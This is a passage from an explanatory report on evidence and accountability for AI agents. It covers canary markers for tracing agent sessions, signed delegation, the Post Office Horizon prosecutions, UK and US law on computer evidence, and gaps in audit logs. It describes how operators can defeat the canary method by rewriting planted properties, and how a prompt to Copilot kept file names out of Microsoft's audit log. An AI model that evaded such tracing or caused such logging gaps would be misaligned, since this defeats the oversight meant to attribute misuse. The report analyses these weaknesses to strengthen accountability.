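Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. The procedure goes as follows:

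1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary in a message, web page or file. If the agent accepts messages, this is easy. If not, the body has to predict where the agent will go next.
2. It notes when the agent reads the canary, for instance from a file that reports being opened.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
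4. The vendor searches the model inputs it logged in that window, and finds the sessions that match and the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result on for legal process.

A random string can serve as the canary if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, a text search found every code placed in conversations and in responses from a test server. On web pages, some codes disappeared when the agent's software extracted the text. When a filter removed strings that looked like tracking codes, 90% of the codes in file names still reached the model, compared with 24% of those in a page's hidden metadata.

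A malicious operator can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, which destroys any exact string. For this case, the paper uses properties that survive paraphrase, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Each property is common, so the authority secretly picks a combination at random. The conversation tests had 30 possible properties. With five planted, the vendor reports a match if it detects at least three.

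The operator may know all 30 properties on the list but not which five were chosen, and must suppress at least three of those five to avoid a match. An operator who always suppresses the same 15 properties will succeed exactly half the time, assuming the rest are detected perfectly. To be certain of success, the operator must suppress at least 28. Suppressing that many should also damage the agent's work, since the properties carry information it needs.

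The table gives the paper's results with five planted properties. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knows the list and rewrites every listed property it finds.

| Material the agent reads | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found, no evasion | After general rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked inputs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
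| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing does little harm to the method except in conversations, where targeted rewriting defeats it four times out of five. Planting nine properties helps, because targeted rewriting then lowered recovery in conversations only from 100% to 84.7%, and it also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. An operator can also refuse any input that contains too many listed properties, but at a stricter setting this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations. That would probably ruin a scammer who needs thousands of victims, but it might not matter to an intruder with a single target.

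Even a low rate of false matches is a serious problem when many conversations are searched. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were active in the search window, a 1.5% rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. A stricter setting with nine planted properties cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a ranked list for staff to review, which seems right. Repeating the test with fresh properties should shorten the list. A random string doesn't have this problem, so the method is much more effective against careless operators than malicious ones.

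The evidence comes from simulations in which a small language model generated the conversations. The estimate of false matches for hacking exercises is based on 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the properties easier to detect. The method assumes an honest vendor with adequate logs, and it can't identify an operator who runs the model on their own hardware. At best, it identifies an account with the vendor. The investigator then has to link that account to a person, who may have lost control of the credential.

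### Was the agent told to do it?

With an agent, the link from act to intention includes a question that rarely arises with ordinary software: did someone tell it to do this, or did it choose to? Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that an outside observer can't generally tell. Their setting is Moltbook, a social network on which all the users are AI agents, each configured by a human with instructions that other users can't see. They state the claim as a conjecture and support it with this argument:

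1. An operator can give an agent any private instructions before observation begins.
2. The observer sees only the agent's post, its timing, the community in which it appears, and the votes and replies.
3. For any post that an agent could write unprompted, some instruction would have produced an identical post at the same time. At the extreme, the operator dictates the text.
4. Everything the observer sees is therefore consistent with both explanations.
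5. So the observer can't determine from one post whether the agent acted on instructions.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is hard to dispute because dictation is possible. The argument rules out certainty about whether a post was instructed, but a post can still be evidence, because two explanations can both be possible without being equally likely. Suppose a certain kind of post, such as an advertisement for the operator's shop, makes up 1 in 100 instructed posts and 1 in 10,000 unprompted ones. Seeing such a post multiplies the odds of instruction by 100.

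In practice, nobody has those frequencies. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents over 12 days, but they don't know which posts were instructed, so their data can't test the conjecture. They found that 52% of agents with weak signs of an established account, such as low reputation scores or an unverified email address, posted once and stopped, compared with 18% of those with strong signs. This difference doesn't show how much human direction either group had.

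They allow one exception, based on timing. If an agent responds to a surprising public event faster than a human could write and send an instruction, the response was more likely the agent's own. A slow response proves nothing, because the agent could have delayed. Even a fast response is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it rules out only an instruction sent after the event. An operator could have written "attack any company that announces a merger" a week earlier, and the agent would then react within a second to an announcement the operator never saw.

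The conjecture also assumes that the observer has no access to the agent's configuration. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that a platform could partly resolve the question by disclosing its agents' instructions. An employer investigating its own agent may therefore be much better placed than a stranger to answer it, if someone kept the instructions and the employer has reason to trust that record.

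### Separate identities and signed delegation

The simplest remedy is to stop agents from logging in as people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, valid for minutes, and a token that names the person it acts for, the task, the permitted tools and an expiry time. It advises against treating agents like the service accounts used for ordinary software, which often have permanent passwords and permissions that nobody reviews. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar recommendation under the heading of traceable identity, and adds that an agent must not be able to transfer its credentials.

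On files1, the agent would have its own account and login identifier, so the deletion would no longer appear under 1204. If the gateway logged the token, it would show that the agent was working for rkhan on a disk-space task.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that an agent's owner sign the delegation, so that anyone can check which person authorised which agent and until when. The owner can revoke the delegation early. Payment companies are building narrower versions. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. Another approach keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. In MiniScope, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an intermediary holds the credentials and makes requests for the agent. Such an intermediary would also be a good place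 to record those requests, since the agent doesn't control it.

Existing login standards can record a chain of agents, such as a user authorising agent A, which passed the work to agent B. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority passed along it, so B may be able to do everything the user can. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a proof that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

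*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) argues that systems can issue an agent's token without being required to check the human behind it, and proposes linking the human and the agent biometrically. That would make it harder to start an agent with a stolen password, but it wouldn't stop the attack Ellison and Schneier describe, in which malicious software waits for a genuine fingerprint and then substitutes its own request.

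Signed delegation also provides little evidence about individual actions. For a purchase, the user can approve the exact item and price. But an agent that is freeing disk space picks its commands as it goes, so rkhan can sign the task but not each deletion, unless she approves them one at a time, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. Her signature on "free disk space" would be good evidence that she started the work, but not that she wanted orders.db deleted.

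Criminals have no reason to register their agents, so Chocron and colleagues designed a method that doesn't require registration. An operator who does register can still sign a harmless-looking task and put the real instructions in the agent's private configuration.

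## Computer records as evidence: the Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024). Many were subpostmasters, who run local branches, and the main evidence was often a shortfall calculated by the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon. Faults in the software could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2024 the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions, including some that other prosecutors had obtained, as Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

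In the maintenance session on files1, the technician under suspicion could have altered the server's log, whereas in the Horizon cases the accuser and its contractor controlled the records and the accused couldn't inspect them.

### How a branch came to be short

*Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal's judgment on 42 of the convictions, explains how the accounts worked. The computer company Fujitsu ran Horizon, which reached branches in 2000. Horizon recorded every transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The subpostmaster counted the cash and declared it daily. Trading periods lasted one week at first and later four or five. At the end of each, the subpostmaster had to complete a statement before the branch could move into the next period.

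Suppose a branch starts with £10,000, takes in £4,000 and pays out £3,000. It should hold £11,000. If a fault makes the software count a £2,000 deposit twice, Horizon will expect £13,000, and the till will appear to be £2,000 short even though it holds the correct amount. Nobody recorded £2,000 leaving the branch. The software calculates the shortfall by subtracting the cash in the till from the expected total, so an error in that total makes the shortfall wrong too.

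Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute its figures. They could call a helpline, but the Post Office treated a shortfall as an undisputed debt even while they were challenging it. They had to pay it from their own money or future income, and the Post Office led them to understand that they would lose their posts if they didn't.

Some subpostmasters borrowed money to cover the shortfalls. Others declared cash they didn't have so that their branch could keep trading, which was the crime of false accounting. When auditors later counted the till, they found less cash than Horizon had recorded and a false statement by the subpostmaster. A fault in Horizon could have caused both, but they looked like two pieces of evidence for theft.

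### The audit data and the error logs

Fujitsu kept a second record, called ARQ data, which the Court of Appeal describes as a complete and accurate record of every keystroke branch staff made in Horizon. In the example above, it would show that someone entered the deposit only once, and comparing it with the accounts would expose the double counting.

The prosecution could not use the keystrokes in the ARQ data to show a theft, though, because taking banknotes from a till involves no typing. Even if the keystrokes matched the accounts, the cash might be missing because of a mistyped amount, a miscount or a dishonest assistant.

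Anyone reading the data also needed to know which faults to look for, and Fujitsu had that information. When a subpostmaster's call reached its investigators, they opened a report called a PEAK, and these reports fed into a Known Error Log. One PEAK, dated 17 April 2001, concerned "phantom sales", transactions that hardware problems appeared to have created. It covered several branches and recorded that more than one subpostmaster was unhappy that nobody had investigated properly.

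The Post Office had a contractual right to any information Fujitsu held about Horizon. Some of the 42 asked for ARQ data. As far as the Court of Appeal could discover, the Post Office did not disclose a single PEAK or Known Error Log in any of the 42 cases. A defendant who told the court that Horizon must have made a mistake therefore had no document showing that it had ever made one, although Fujitsu, which supplied the prosecution's data, held many such documents.

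### Remote access

Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. This emerged only during a civil case that about 550 subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. The judge, Peter Fraser, addressed this access in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019).

In the version of Horizon that branches used until 2010, support staff could insert transactions into a branch's records. Some of these carried a counter number that no real counter used, so a reader who knew the convention could identify them. But staff could also insert a transaction through the branch's own counter, which made it look like the subpostmaster's work. In the online version that followed, some Fujitsu staff had privileged access to the central database of branch transactions. Until 2015, the log of their sessions recorded when they logged in and out but not what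 they did.

That log can prove that a privileged user was connected on a given afternoon, but not that the user left a particular branch's accounts alone. The Post Office relied on detailed records of what subpostmasters typed, while the records of the people who could alter those accounts were much less detailed.

Remote changes mattered in court even if they caused few of the shortfalls. The prosecutions depended on the inference that an entry under a branch's name came from someone in the branch. Because Fujitsu could also make such entries, the prosecution had to rule out in each case that it had done so, and the records were often not good enough to do this.

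### Was Horizon "robust"?

The Post Office responded to complaints by saying that Horizon was robust. In August 2010, after *Computer Weekly* and two Members of Parliament had raised concerns, its head of product and branch accounting, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending both versions of the system. Ismay wrote that the Post Office remained satisfied that the money was missing because of theft, and he cited its successful prosecutions as support. This reasoning was circular because prosecutors had used Horizon's figures to obtain the convictions.

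Ismay also considered an independent review, and warned that "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court". He wrote that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. The Post Office did not appoint outside reviewers until 2012, when it chose the firm Second Sight. Second Sight concluded that in some circumstances Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view.

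In the High Court, Fraser rejected a statistical argument from the Post Office's expert witness that Horizon was "robust". The argument was roughly that Horizon handled an enormous number of transactions and got most of them right, so a fault may reasonably seem an unlikely explanation for any one branch's loss.

A system can be right about almost every account and still be wrong about most of the shortfalls it reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 branches each close 12 accounts a year, and a fault puts a false shortfall into one account in 1,000. Horizon is then right in 99.9% of accounts, but it still produces 120 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes 60 real shortfalls and nothing else causes any, two-thirds of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false. Prosecutors saw only the accounts with shortfalls, so they needed to know how many of those shortfalls came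 from faults. Nobody could work that out while the Post Office assumed that every unexplained loss was the subpostmaster's responsibility.

Fraser had evidence of actual faults. Internal Post Office documents, the earliest from November 2000, showed that some staff believed Horizon was causing discrepancies. The Post Office's investigations of complaints could be very thin. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, which reproduces a judgment from the same litigation, describes the case of Mrs Stubbs, whose Member of Parliament had been promised a full investigation. On the material before the court, that investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

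Fraser concluded that the pre-2010 system was "not remotely robust" and that its online successor was only somewhat better for most of its life. Faults could create false shortfalls, and had done so many times.

The Court of Appeal adopted his findings of fact and quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. It held that these defendants could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. The other three appeals failed because the court did not consider Horizon's reliability essential to the case against those defendants.

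A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, on the human impact, in July 2025. Evidence to the inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of faults that a subpostmaster could not have seen from the counter, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. By the end of September 2026, the state had paid more than £1.7 billion to over 14,000 claimants, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

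### Section 69 and the presumption

When Horizon arrived, the law on computer evidence in England and Wales had just changed. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A party could not use a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless it showed two things:

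1. There were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer.
2. The computer was operating properly at all material times, or any fault had not affected the document or the accuracy of its contents.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999. From 2000 the courts applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly at the relevant time. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have been malfunctioning, and the party relying on the evidence must then prove that it wasn't.

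In theory this requires little of the defendant, but in the Horizon cases the obvious way to raise the doubt was to produce a PEAK or a Known Error Log, and only the other side had those. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. It then prosecuted without having to show that Horizon worked.

The case for the presumption is mostly practical. Nearly every prosecution now involves some computer evidence, even in high-volume cases such as driving offences, and most of that evidence is accurate. If prosecutors had to prove that every device had worked, trials would take longer and some would collapse over faults that made no difference. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022), the previous government said the presumption should stay because it applied widely and a defendant could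 rebut it.

Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who has campaigned for reform, drew the opposite conclusion from the first of these. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she asks how something so pervasive can remain "above the law". Her point is good, but it doesn't remove the cost. That cost is an argument against fully testing every text message and speed camera, but a much weaker one against making a company hand over its list of known faults when a defendant disputes a figure that its software calculated.

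Solicitors Journal reports the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the Law Commission relied on the false beliefs that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed. If both were true, the presumption would be fairly safe, since an honest user would notice the error and could describe it. But neither was true of the double-counted deposit, because the subpostmaster typed the right amount and could see only that the total was wrong.

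Lack of access makes computer evidence harder to challenge. As Computer Weekly put it in January 2025, the party without access to Horizon had to explain how it was unreliable, while the party with access had no matching duty to reveal what might be wrong with it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) also observes that the person challenging computer evidence is often the one who knows least about the technology.

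It is harder to say how much of the injustice came from the presumption. When the Ministry of Justice announced its review in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it attributed the miscarriages to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. It also accepted that a change might better equip defendants to question the evidence against them.

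An older case gives the ministry some support. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran on a single computer. Investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. Flinders describes the case of Patricia Owen, who was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000. Section 69 was still in force, but it didn't prevent her conviction. Owen died in 2003, and in March 2026 her family was still waiting for the Court of Appeal to decide the case.

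Section 69 would probably have helped some of the Horizon defendants. The Post Office would have needed somebody to vouch for the system, and a defence lawyer could have asked that person about the error logs. But a witness who had never seen the logs could have honestly sworn that the computer was operating properly. Restoring the section without a duty to disclose known faults would still allow such testimony.

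### The attempt at reform

The Ministry of Justice ran its call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it.

The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software *generates*, such as evidence from accounting programs like Horizon and from automated fraud detection. It wanted to leave out evidence that a device merely *captures or records*, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of what investigators extracted from a mobile phone.

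The distinction between captured and computed records is hard to apply to audit trails, which can contain both. A gateway's recording of someone typing looks like captured evidence, but a log entry that records a deletion as successful is written by a program using its own test of success. Horizon had both kinds of record, because it captured keystrokes and calculated shortfalls. But remote access meant that a transaction that appeared to have been entered by the branch might have come from Fujitsu. A court that exempted captured records from scrutiny would have had to accept that transaction without checking who entered it.

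A response by legal academics avoids some of this difficulty. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the burden on the prosecution and applying three tiers of scrutiny, depending on the type of software, so that simple devices would not need the same examination as a national accounting system.

Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster, and had already proposed amendments to other bills in 2024. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, pointed out that an opposition peer who supported the effort that April was by December the minister answering for the government (Parallel Parliament, 2024). On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that a lone defendant can't take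 on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box". She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, suggested that a solution might be possible.

On 10 March, Chakrabarti returned with a different text, which would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This meets much of the objection about cost, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only where there was a real dispute. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot read from a letter in which Levitt said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said that these countries' criminal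 courts had not ground to a halt.

Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked how a defendant would make a case under any new process "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". Arbuthnot said the outcome left in place the absurdity that the law treats computer evidence as reliable. New procedural rules could still help considerably, for instance by requiring early disclosure of error logs, but that depends on their wording. In September 2026, seventeen months after the call for evidence closed, the ministry was still promising on its page to respond "in due course".

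### Machine records in US federal courts

In US federal courts, a party offering a record must first produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims, under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. One way is to describe the system that made the record and show that it gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of testifying. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* contrasts Rule 901's low standard with stricter proposals for AI. A company in the Post Office's position could probably meet the Rule 901 standard with a certificate from its contractor, though its opponent would get notice and could contest the certificate.

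The main proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to some machine output that a party offers without an expert. The version that US Courts (2025) published covered "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and exempted simple scientific instruments. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated evidence" too broad. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, feared that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

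In May 2026 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held the proposal back for further study and redrafted it to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, and would also require notice to the other side. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it probably excludes ordinary audit logs and accounting programs like Horizon.

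Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at hearings on 15 October struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

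## Completeness: what a missing entry shows

Until 2015, Fujitsu's log of privileged sessions on Horizon recorded only logins and logouts, so a search of it for changes to a branch's accounts would have found nothing, whether or not anyone had made any.

Investigators often have to decide what a missing entry means. For example, the technician in the maintenance session, rkhan, might deny copying customers.csv to cloud storage, and the employer might find no upload in the provider's log. To conclude that no upload took place, the employer needs five premises:

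1. Uploads are a kind of event that the provider's log covers.
2. Logging of uploads was on that afternoon.
3. No fault or overload lost the entry before it reached storage.
4. Nobody has deleted the entry since, whether to hide something or to save space.
5. The employer's search would have found the entry.

If any of these is false, the employer could find nothing even though the upload happened.

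### Events that leave no entry

Every logger covers only some kinds of event. Nitro, the Linux logger that Zhao and colleagues built, monitors 68 system calls that they consider critical, but Linux has more than 300. An investigator can't infer anything from the absence of the other calls from Nitro's log.

A logger can also miss events that it normally covers. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that reads a company's documents and answers questions about them. When a user asks it to summarise a file, Microsoft's audit log should record which file Copilot opened. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that it sometimes didn't. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer was enough to keep the file out of the log. Korman came across this while trying to generate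 audit entries to test a product, so ordinary users had probably caused the same gap by accident.

Pistachio describes the resulting log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more exactly that the log had an entry for the conversation with Copilot, but the entry lacked the file's name. An administrator counting Copilot conversations would therefore have seen nothing odd, and searching for a stolen file's name would not have shown that Copilot had opened it.

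Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August 2025, and that it had no plans to tell customers. Organisations that used Copilot before that date may unknowingly have audit logs with missing file names. A hospital with such a log couldn't use it to show that nobody had read a patient's file through Copilot.

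A vendor's documentation is not conclusive evidence of what a log covers. Microsoft stated that Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, logged administrative activities by default for every customer, but Datadog Security Labs found that some of the listed activities produced no entries. Performing the action on a test account and checking for an entry is safer than relying on the documentation.

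Organisations can also be wrong about what their systems log. Brandy Wityak, who handles incidents for the security company LevelBlue, gives examples in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. Clients have taken three days to answer a request for logs, then reported that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. Some believed they were logging certain events when they weren't.

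### Entries lost on the way to storage

In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of its customers' cloud security logs for more than two weeks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024) traces the loss to a fix for Microsoft's log collection service, which triggered a bug in the monitoring agents that upload log data to an internal platform. Some agents began to fail around 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and two weeks later began restarting the agents periodically, which only partly helped. Some of the data is permanently lost. The affected records included sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's account system, and alerts from its security monitoring service. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back the change responsible and contacted every affected customer.

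Only some agents failed, so the logs continued with entries missing. An investigator checking the sign-ins for 10 September might have seen hundreds of normal entries and assumed the log was working.

Overload can also cause missing entries. A logger usually holds new entries in a buffer, a fixed amount of memory, until another program writes them to disk. Suppose the buffer has room for 10,000 entries and the program can write 5,000 a second. If a busy server starts producing 20,000 a second, the buffer gains 15,000 a second and fills in two-thirds of a second. The logger must then either make the server wait or drop three of every four entries.

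Zhao and colleagues measured such losses for four loggers in seven stress tests, running each test 30 times.

| Logger | Mail-server simulation | File search | Compiling the Linux kernel | Range over all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% | 30.9% to 98.0% |
| eAudit-SEC | 35.7% | 48.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% to 52.1% |
| eAudit | 1.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 4.9% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 2.2% |

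Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that other logging systems lost 31% to 98% of their data, but that range comes from QuickLog2 alone. QuickLog2 adds tamper protection to Linux Audit, which already drops entries under load. eAudit, which has no such protection, never lost more than 5%. When Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, the resulting system, eAudit-SEC, lost up to half. An organisation that installs a logger to detect altered entries may therefore end up with fewer entries, unless the logger's designers addressed tampering and data loss together, as Nitro's did.

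The researchers got these figures under the heaviest load they applied and didn't measure losses under everyday work. A typical office server probably loses far less. But its losses would come mostly at its busiest moments, and an intruder could create such a moment by copying thousands of files.

Some loggers drop entries on purpose. Nitro-R, a variant of Nitro, discards an entry if the same process has made the same system call with the same arguments within the past second. This saves a lot of space, but a single entry in its log could stand for one call or many.

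### Logs that nobody kept

Storing logs is expensive, and many companies choose to store few of them. Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management 2026* is a survey of 450 senior managers at companies with annual revenue of at least $750 million. Half of the organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*. The companies spend an average of nearly $2.5 million a year each on logging tools, and two-thirds of respondents said their approach to logs now costs more than it is worth.

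Dynatrace sells log-management software, so it benefits if companies think their current tools are too expensive. The 86% figure is also an average of what managers reported, and much of the discarded material may be repetitive. The survey is better evidence of how companies discard entries. They shorten storage periods, keep only a sample of common entries, and stop collecting whole categories that seem redundant. If a company keeps one in ten of its entries for routine file reads, it loses the other 90%, which may include a thief's. The teams that make these cuts are usually responsible for spending, while a separate security team needs the entries later.

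Storage periods can be very short. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 of the security company's own investigations from November 2024 to October 2025. Cases in which logs had expired doubled from the previous report, largely because some firewalls (devices that filter network traffic) keep entries for seven days by default, or even 24 hours. The median intrusion in those cases went undetected for three days. A firewall that keeps entries for 24 hours would usually have lost the record of how the intrusion began before anyone detected it.

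Missing firewall logs also make it harder to tell whether intruders stole data. Sophos confirmed data theft in 49.8% of its ransomware cases and considered it possible in about another 4%. Missing firewall logs contributed to the doubt in most of the uncertain cases.

Longer storage helps. Microsoft raised its default retention period for audit logs from 90 to 180 days after Chinese hackers read email belonging to US government agencies in 2023. Even with that default, a company that discovers an intrusion eight months after it happened will find that the logs from that time have been deleted.

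### Searches that miss an entry

A search can miss an entry that exists. Even when Copilot's logging works as Microsoft intended, the log records a summarised file under "CopilotInteraction" rather than "FileAccessed", the label it uses when a person opens a document. Korman thinks this is correct, since the user didn't open the file directly, but an investigator who searches only for FileAccessed entries will miss everything the user read through Copilot. A search can also fail because the investigator uses the wrong time zone, looks for a file's old name, or queries the wrong server.

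An investigator can test a search by running it on an event that is known to have happened. If rkhan's colleague uploaded a file that morning and the same query doesn't find that upload, then finding no upload by rkhan isn't evidence that rkhan uploaded nothing.

### How often investigators find logs missing

In the newest count, Cisco Talos (2026), whose team helps organisations respond to intrusions, found insufficient logging in 42% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 18% the quarter before. In several of these cases, nobody could establish how the intruder had got in or how much data had been taken. Cisco Talos reports percentages without the number of cases, so the increase may partly reflect which clients happened to call. Its figure also combines logs that intruders deleted with logs that had expired or never existed.

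*Nowhere, man* gives no overall figure for missing logs, but it ranks them second in a list of findings, between one at 59% of cases and another at 29%. Their share must lie in that range.

Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) separated the causes of missing logs. Logs were missing in 47% of its 413 cases from 2024. They were unavailable in 20% of all cases, intruders had cleared them in 17%, and they had expired in 7%. Deletion by intruders therefore accounts for a little over a third of the cases with missing logs. "Unavailable" could cover both logs that never existed and logs that nobody could find, but it excludes logs that Sophos knew an intruder had cleared.

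In an older Sophos report, logs were missing in 42% of the 232 cases, and intruders had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those, or about 34% of all attacks. The headline of BQ Prime's article, *Cybercriminals Disabled Or Wiped Out Telemetry Logs In 82% Of Attacks*, wrongly applies the 82% to all attacks. The 34% is still twice the later figure, but the two sets of cases differ. The 2024 set includes many customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. Logs were missing in 39% of their cases, compared with 66% for clients who called Sophos only after an attack.

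All these cases come from organisations that had a serious incident and hired help, so they don't give the rate for organisations in general. They do show that a gap in a log doesn't by itself establish that anyone was hiding something, even after a known attack. The two Sophos reports that give causes differ widely on how often the gap was deliberate: intruders had cleared the logs in about a third of the 2024 cases with missing logs, but had disabled or wiped them in 82% of such cases in the older report.

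### Making gaps visible

A missing entry is better evidence that an event didn't happen if lost entries can be detected. The simplest way to make them detectable is to number the entries. An investigator who sees entry 5018 followed by 5021 knows that two are missing.

The logger has to assign each sequence number before the point where entries can get lost. If the kernel numbers each event as it happens and a full buffer then drops two, the log shows a gap. If the program that writes to disk assigns the numbers, it never receives the dropped entries and numbers the surviving ones consecutively. Each log on each machine also needs its own counter. If ten servers shared one, the log from files1 would be full of gaps just because other servers had used those numbers.

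Numbering can't show that entries are missing from the end. If the last entry is 5021, there may or may not have been a 5022. Many systems therefore write a heartbeat, an entry made at a fixed interval only to show that the logger is running. With one heartbeat a minute, an investigator can tell to within about a minute when a logger stopped. Heartbeats are less likely to reveal occasional losses. If a logger loses 2% of its entries at random, there is a 30% chance that all 60 heartbeats in a given hour will arrive.

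A heartbeat also doesn't prove that the logger is recording deletions or uploads. To test this, an administrator can have a script delete a dummy file every hour and check for the entry. Picus, a security company, runs similar tests on a larger scale, simulating attacks on its customers' systems and measuring whether they generate logs and alerts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (2026), logging improved in the company's 2026 results, but alerts did not improve as much. An attack can therefore be logged without anyone knowing to look for it.

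An alarm when logging fails shortens the gap if somebody responds. Microsoft took about three days to detect its logging fault in 2024 and much longer to fix it. Some software can avoid the gap by refusing to continue. Boundary and sudo, for example, can be set to do this when they lose contact with their recording storage. With those settings, a completed session is some evidence that the recorder was working.

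Deliberate deletion can leave a trace too. When someone uses Windows' standard tool to clear a log, Windows writes an entry numbered 1102 for the security log or 104 for the system log. Sophos advises organisations to watch for both. Cisco Talos recommends sending entries to another machine and keeping them for at least 90 days, so that they survive if an intruder wipes the original log.

### Estimating coverage from a second record

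An investigator can measure how much a log misses by comparing it with a second record of the same events. Suppose the employer picks 100 commands at random from a month of gateway recordings and looks for each one in the kernel's log on files1. If 92 are there, the log's estimated coverage is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 96%. Finding 920 out of 1,000 would narrow the interval to about 90% to 94%.

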